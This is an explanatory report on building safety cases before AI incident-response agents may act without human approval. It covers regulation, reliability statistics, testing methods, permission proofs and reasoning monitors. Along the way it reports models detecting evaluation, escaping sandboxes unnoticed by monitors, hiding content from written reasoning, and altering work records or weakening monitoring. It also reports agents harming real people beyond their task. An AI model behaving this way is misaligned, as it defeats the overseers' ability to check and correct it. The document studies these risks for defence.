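The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. The National Law Review reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July and moved the date for Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) separately lists the amendment's special provisions for machinery.

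Under the 2024 text of the Act, most systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if someone significantly changes their design. A fixed controller for a distillation tower might therefore stay exempt for years, while an agent whose developer regularly replaces its language model and adds tools could lose the exemption much sooner.

### Which of these texts bind?

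Almost none of the AI-specific texts creates a duty yet for a company that wants to automate its incident response.

| Text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| CISA's guidance | Voluntary |
| The nuclear regulators' paper | Neither a requirement nor official guidance |
| EASA's concept papers | Not binding; consultation on the latest draft closed in August |
| EASA's first proposed AI rules | Comments closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September |
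| The EU AI Act's high-risk rules | Law, but not applicable until December 2027 or August 2028 |

EASA's proposed rules cover AI that assists people or works with them, but not Level 3 AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that EASA wants to encourage "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. The AI Act's requirements are also meant to reach aircraft this way, because the Act amends aviation law instead of regulating aircraft directly.

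Companies using AI must still obey their industry's existing safety law. An airliner has to meet the same limits on catastrophic failures with or without AI, and a nuclear operating company has to convince its regulator that the plant is safe. The three nuclear regulators each reserve the right to make their own assessment, so acceptance in one country does not guarantee acceptance in another.

The texts broadly agree that people must be able to intervene and that more dangerous uses need stronger evidence. CISA and the nuclear regulators also want conventional systems to contain an AI failure. The texts disagree most clearly over whether AI may perform safety functions. The AI Act regulates AI safety components, which implies that companies may use them, while CISA advises against giving language models that role. A European water company could therefore comply with the Act and still go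 against the advice of the German and Dutch agencies that signed CISA's guidance.

### The gap around cloud services

Ordinary cloud operations often fall outside these rules, even when hospitals and airlines depend on the services. CISA's guidance covers computers that interact with physical equipment. Nuclear and aviation regulators oversee plants and aircraft, but they do not generally decide how a cloud company restarts its servers.

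The AI Act comes closer because its list of high-risk uses includes critical digital infrastructure, but it covers only safety components. It would probably classify an AI system that controls a data centre's fire alarms as high-risk, but not an agent that moves a hospital's patient records to other servers in the same building, even though a mistake by that agent could leave doctors without the records for hours. Cybersecurity law such as the EU's NIS2 directive applies to many cloud providers, but it focuses on managing security risks and reporting incidents, and does not specify which automated repairs need approval.

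The cloud company may see that a database is slow without knowing that a hospital uses it to check drug allergies, so it might rank the incident as minor and let an agent handle it alone. The hospital knows how much harm an outage could do but has no say over the agent unless it negotiates one in its contract. It can also reduce that harm by keeping a way to work without the service.

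## What must a safety case show before approval is removed?

A safety case must show that the actions an agent takes without approval are safe enough in one stated setting, and explain why the evidence supports that conclusion. For an agent that restarts failed copies of a web service, the case must cover what the agent may act on, what limits its mistakes, what detects them, when a person takes over, and how the service recovers without the agent. A good record is rarely enough on its own, because harmful actions should be so rare that most companies would need years to measure how often they occur.

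### Claim, argument, evidence and context

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York. Companies now write them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings too. The paper uses a definition that ties each case to one application and one operating environment, so a sound safety case for an agent on one service may not cover its use on another.

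A claim is a specific statement that could turn out to be false, such as "if a restart fails, the software pages an engineer within ten minutes". The evidence might be 50 drills in which the page arrived on time. The argument is the reason the drills support the claim, for example that they covered the main ways a restart can fail and that the pager does not depend on the service under repair. The context is the setting in which the claim holds, such as one service and one version of the agent.

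Companies sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case in which the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack is followed directly by the evidence. Without an argument, a reader of the pager example could not tell whether all 50 drills used the same easy fault.

British safety law also requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Even after meeting a numerical target, a company must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a limit of one restart every ten minutes costs $2,000 a year in slower repairs and prevents $1,500 of harm. The limit would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, but the law would probably still require it. If the limit cost $100,000 a year, the company could leave it out.

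The law applies this test to people's health and safety, so the test does not govern most web services. It is still useful for thinking about approval, because approval is a safeguard. A company that wants to remove approval should show either that something else now does the job as well, or that the burden of keeping it would far outweigh the harm it prevents.

### A sketch for one restart agent

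Suppose a company runs 300 copies of a web service, and any customer data on a copy also exists elsewhere. The company wants an agent to restart failed copies without approval. The safety case's main claim is that fewer than one in 1,000 of these restarts will cause users to lose service or data. Five smaller claims support this one.

| Subject | Claim | Possible evidence | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
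| Scope | The agent restarts only copies that have failed a health check for a reason on an approved list | Past incidents, including many that are not on the list | A new fault that looks like a listed one |
| Action limits | A gateway outside the agent permits one restart at a time, and none when spare capacity is low | Deliberately dangerous requests, and a proof about the rules | A second route to the servers |
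| Detection of failure | A separate program notices within five minutes if a restart has not helped or has made things worse | Staged faults, including some that a restart only hides | The program and the agent read the same faulty data |
| Escalation | After two failed restarts or ten minutes, software pages an engineer and withdraws the agent's permission to act | Unannounced drills at night | The outage also disables the pager |
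| Fallback | Engineers can restore the service without the agent | Exercises with the agent switched off | The engineers who knew how have left |

Together, these claims are meant to cover each stage at which a restart can go wrong. If the agent chooses the wrong copy, the gateway limits the loss to one copy out of 300. If the restart does not help, the separate program detects this, and an engineer takes over before the agent can try many more times. The argument fails if a single fault can make several claims false at once, so the company should look for anything the claims share, such as one source of data on spare capacity.

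Safety engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes them in a detailed trial case for a coding agent at a company, RobotCorp, along with "warrants", which state what each step of the argument depends on. The trial case indicates that RobotCorp could make a safety case once it has built the controls and gathered the evidence, but does not conclude that the agent is safe to use yet. A draft like this is useful even if the company never gives the agent permission, because it lists what nobody has tested.

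Work on AI safety cases often concerns much larger dangers than a bad restart, but some of it applies here. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, distinguishes four kinds of argument: that an AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system behaves well even though it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers consider it safe. An agent with a restart tool can interrupt a service, so the first argument cannot be used. The sketch relies mostly on control, which has the advantage that engineers can test a gateway more thoroughly than a language model.

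### When a safety case only confirms what its authors want

The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the case assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years, and misjudged the fire hazard.

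Feakins and colleagues use the established term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They connect it to an objection from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that must argue for one conclusion tends to look for supporting evidence and stop when it has enough.

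Feakins and colleagues accept much of this criticism but blame the way AI developers use safety cases. Many developers finish a system, test it and then argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, engineers begin the case early and change the design to address the hazards they find. An aircraft is safe to fly because of those design decisions, not just because it didn't crash in testing. Engineers then have to keep the case up to date until the system goes out of service.

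Starting the safety case early gives engineers time to act on bad news, but the people writing it usually work for the company that wants to deploy the agent, so they still have an incentive to argue that it is safe. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence examined risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This is a weak objection to using both. A company can get some of the same benefit by writing down, before the trial, which results would keep approval in place, and by paying someone outside the team to find defeaters.

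### How many safe restarts are enough?

Suppose the company wants 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one restart in 1,000 is harmful. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* restarts would be 0.999 to the power *n*. That chance falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 restarts. The table assumes 20 incidents a month and one restart per incident.

| Harmful restarts seen | Restarts needed | Time needed |
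|---|---|---|
| None | About 3,000 | 12.5 years |
| One | About 4,740 | Nearly 20 years |
| Two | About 6,300 | 26 years |

An agent that is good enough may well fail this test. With a true harm rate of one in 2,000 restarts, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 restarts without harm. If the company starts counting again after each failure, an agent with a rate of exactly one in 1,000 has a 40 per cent chance of passing by luck at least once in ten attempts.

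The restarts also have to be independent. If 100 incidents led to 30 restarts each, and restarts during the same incident tend to go well or badly together, the company has closer to 100 pieces of evidence than 3,000. With 100, a clean record supports only the claim that the rate of harmful restarts is below 3 per cent. The company also has to detect the harm. If its checks catch half of all harmful restarts, it needs about 6,000 restarts with no detected harm to support the same claim as 3,000 with perfect detection.

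A low error rate for each action can still be too high for a whole incident. In a speech reported in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026), Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said that an agent with an error rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 35 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. (The figure is 37 per cent if the errors are independent.) If one in 1,000 of an agent's changes is harmful and it makes 20 changes during each incident, it would do harm in about one incident in 50.

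### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 describe the limits of this approach for software whose failure could kill people. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers failure rates as low as one per billion hours, the limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. By the arithmetic above, a company would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies of the software running at once.

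Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that an observer who starts with almost no opinion about a program, then watches it run without failure, should give it about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. So after 12.5 years without failure, that observer should give the restart agent only about a 50 per cent chance of another 12.5.

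The restart agent's target is far less demanding than an airliner's, and a company with thousands of incidents a month could reach it quickly. The RobotCorp case is more ambitious, since its main claim is that the coding agent has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. To support that claim with a clean record alone, RobotCorp would need about 30,000 three-month periods, or 7,500 years.

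Evidence from before the trial can shorten the wait. Suppose engineers have studied the restart agent's design and think there is an 80 per cent chance that it is sound and does harm only once in 10,000 restarts, and a 20 per cent chance that it has a hidden flaw that does harm once in 100. After 300 clean restarts, which take 15 months, the chance of the flaw falls to about 1 per cent. But if the flaw does harm only once in 500 restarts, which is still twice the limit, the chance falls only to 12 per cent. The result therefore depends on which flaws the engineers considered. Littlewood and Strigini warned that when a trial is short compared with the reliability claimed, most of the confidence has to come from what people believed beforehand.

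The company can also divide the claim between the agent and its gateway. Suppose fewer than one in 100 of the agent's restart requests are harmful, and the gateway lets through fewer than one in ten of the harmful ones. If the two fail independently, fewer than one restart in 1,000 is harmful. To show each part with 95 per cent confidence, the company needs 299 requests from the agent with none harmful, which again takes about 15 months, and 29 dangerous test requests, all blocked by the gateway, which engineers could stage in a day.

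Multiplying the agent's average error rate by the gateway's average miss rate assumes that the two are independent, and they may not be. Ghanem gives the chance that a mistake gets through as the product of these averages plus their covariance, which measures how far the two rates rise and fall together. Suppose that in the easiest 90 per cent of incidents the agent is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the gateway misses 5 per cent of its mistakes. In the other 10 per cent, the agent is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the gateway misses 60 per cent of its mistakes. Multiplying the averages predicts a harmful action in about one in 330 incidents, but the true rate is about one in 80.

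Butler and Finelli rejected a similar shortcut, in which several teams write the same program separately, because nobody could test whether the programs fail independently at such low failure rates. Ghanem recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 such programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### Replaying, shadowing and breaking things

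A company that cannot wait 12 years can test an agent on the logs of past incidents. Such a replay could cover 3,000 incidents in days, but the logs show only what followed the engineers' actions. If the agent makes the same choice as the engineers in 2,850 incidents, nobody knows what its choices would have led to in the other 150. Those 150 are 5 per cent of the total, fifty times the rate in the claim. The agent may also have already seen how the incidents were resolved, for example in its own archive of closed tickets.

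In shadow running, the agent proposes a remedy during a live incident, but an engineer decides and acts. This tests the agent under current conditions, including missing data and faults nobody has seen before. It is as slow as ordinary operation, and it does not show how the agent behaves after its own remedy fails, because the engineer has usually fixed the problem by then. Engineers should record their choice before they see the agent's because, as Ghanem points out, a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer an independent check.

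Google has built a more systematic version of replay. Papapanagiotou and colleagues sort its evaluation data into three grades. Automatic rules produce the "bronze" answers, programs produce the "silver" ones, and human experts verify the "gold" ones. Google uses the gold set to calibrate how far it can trust the silver answers. It chooses a varied sample of incidents for expert review so that common faults do not dominate. Every night it tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. An AI model grades the investigation, and fixed rules score the final remedy.

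A test cannot show that an agent is more reliable than the reference answers, or gold answers, used to score it. If one gold answer in 50 is wrong, the test cannot establish an error rate of one in 1,000. Engineers create many gold answers by accepting, changing or rejecting the software's suggestion at the end of an incident. This saves them work, but a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is only nearly right. Repeating the same 500 incidents for six nights does not amount to 3,000 independent tests. Agreement with an expert shows that the agent chose the expected remedy, but does not establish that the remedy was harmless.

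Only fault injection, in which engineers break something on purpose, tests the whole response. They might fill a server's memory, feed the agent a false reading or cut its connection to the pager, then watch what it does. These tests give the best evidence for the rows on detection, escalation and fallback, because the situations that call for them are too rare to wait for. But engineers can stage only the faults they think of, and a staged fault may be easier to handle than a real one, as it was in Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS.

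Unlike a pump or valve, an AI agent may recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs of one test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. This does not prove that the model would have behaved differently in real use, but a safety case should not treat staged and real incidents as interchangeable unless someone has checked that the agent acts the same way in both.

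### What a proof about permissions leaves out

AWS offers a different kind of evidence with Greenlight, a service it released as a preview in December 2026. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight denies an agent every tool and network destination the company has not approved. A language model drafts detailed rules from material such as the company's procedures and past tool calls. Greenlight then applies automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules. It looks for conflicting rules and for paths to anything outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a new rule, staff can see which past actions it would have blocked.

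A gateway outside the agent enforces the approved rules, so the agent cannot change them. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) had announced a similar control a year earlier. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted by CBINEWS in *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), thinks the main advance is that Greenlight examines every order in which an agent could use its tools. This lets it find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent might be allowed to adjust a health check and to restart any copy that fails one. It could then make every copy fail and restart them all.

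For the restart agent, a proof that no sequence of actions can restart two copies within ten minutes would be much stronger evidence than 3,000 tests, because it covers sequences that nobody has tried. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS's view that repeated testing is no longer necessary and that companies will have to test each rule only once. That may be enough for the rules, but the agent still needs repeated testing because it can obey the rule without fixing the problem. Between 10 pm and 6 am, it could restart 48 healthy copies, one every ten minutes, while the broken copy went on losing requests.

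The proof also assumes, as Dickson notes, that tools accurately report what they did. If a faulty tool wrongly reports spare capacity, the agent can follow every rule and still overload the service. Dickson also notes that some checks end without an answer. A proof about one gateway does not establish that the agent has no access to another. As Dickson puts it, mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right. Greenlight could therefore provide strong evidence for the sketch's row on action limits but almost none for its row on scope, which depends on whether the agent has diagnosed the fault correctly.

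### Can the agent's written reasoning count as evidence?

Many AI agents write out their reasoning as they work. A company could have a second AI model read this text and stop the agent if something looks wrong, and cite this monitoring in its safety case. OpenAI already describes monitorability as "a core pillar" of its safety cases. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

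AISI has tracked monitorability in its tests of new models. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the features that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing down any working. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The test covered only mathematics, but a model that can do this could probably also choose which server to restart without writing down its real reason.

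The researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test does not show how often models leave things out without being told to. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

Monitoring only the agent's actions is not a safe replacement for approval. AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of its runs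 overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

There is also evidence for reading agents' written reasoning. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their work or weaken the company's monitoring, their written reasoning remained transparent. METR found no evidence that agents had successfully tampered with that reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when the misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to plan.

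A bad restart takes very little planning, so it is close to the worst case for monitoring that reads the agent's reasoning. The restart agent's safety case can treat alarming text as a reason to stop the agent, but it should treat innocent-looking text as only weak evidence of safety. Limits on the number and timing of restarts are a better basis for the safety case because they work regardless of the agent's reasoning.

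Written reasoning may also become less valuable from one model to the next. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, while later stages of training can increase its control over what it writes. They call these abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

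### When old evidence stops counting

A clean record is evidence about the version of the agent that produced it. If the supplier replaces the model every three months and the company has 20 incidents a month, each version handles only 60 incidents. Sixty clean restarts support the claim that the harm rate is below about 5 per cent, but that bound is fifty times the limit. The company can add the records of earlier versions only if it has reason to think that the new one behaves similarly, and a model that is better on average can still be worse at handling one kind of fault.

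RobotCorp's main claim covers "any updates" to its agent during the three months. To support that claim, a company would need evidence about how it tests and approves updates, as well as about the current model. It could instead keep one version of the model for as long as possible. Evidence about the gateway and the pager mostly still applies after the model changes, which is another reason to base the case on them.

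The agent can also become more dangerous without changing, if the mix of incidents changes. Suppose 90 per cent of incidents are memory leaks, where one restart in 10,000 is harmful, and 10 per cent are faulty settings, where one in 200 is. The overall rate is about one in 1,700, which meets the target. If a new release makes the two kinds of incident equally common, the rate rises to about one in 390.

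The safety case should list the events that require the agent to go back to getting approval before it acts, and what has to happen before it can act alone again.

| Event | Why the old evidence may not apply | What the company should do first |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, new instructions or new tools | The agent may choose differently | Repeat the replay and fault tests, then run it in shadow |
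| Less spare capacity, or copies that now hold unsaved data | The same restart can do more harm | Reset the gateway's limits and test them |
| A growing share of unfamiliar incidents | The agent earned its record on other faults | Collect shadow results for the new type |
| A harmful restart, or a dangerous request that the gateway blocked | The agent may be less reliable than the company claimed | Find the cause and check the claim against the full record |
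| A failed test of the pager, the logs or the fallback | A person may be unable to take over | Repair it and repeat the test |

AISI followed a similar procedure with its own work in 2026. During a test of hacking ability, agents with internet access acted against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. It made the changes and resumed most testing about two months after reporting the incident. Naming the conditions at the start made it harder for AISI to resume testing just because the pause had become inconvenient.

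Software can withdraw the agent's permission within seconds of most of these events, but someone must then be available to approve its actions. If the company has stopped keeping engineers on call because the agent performed well, a model update on a Friday evening could leave failed copies waiting until Monday. The safety case must therefore show that enough trained people will still be available when the agent loses its permission.
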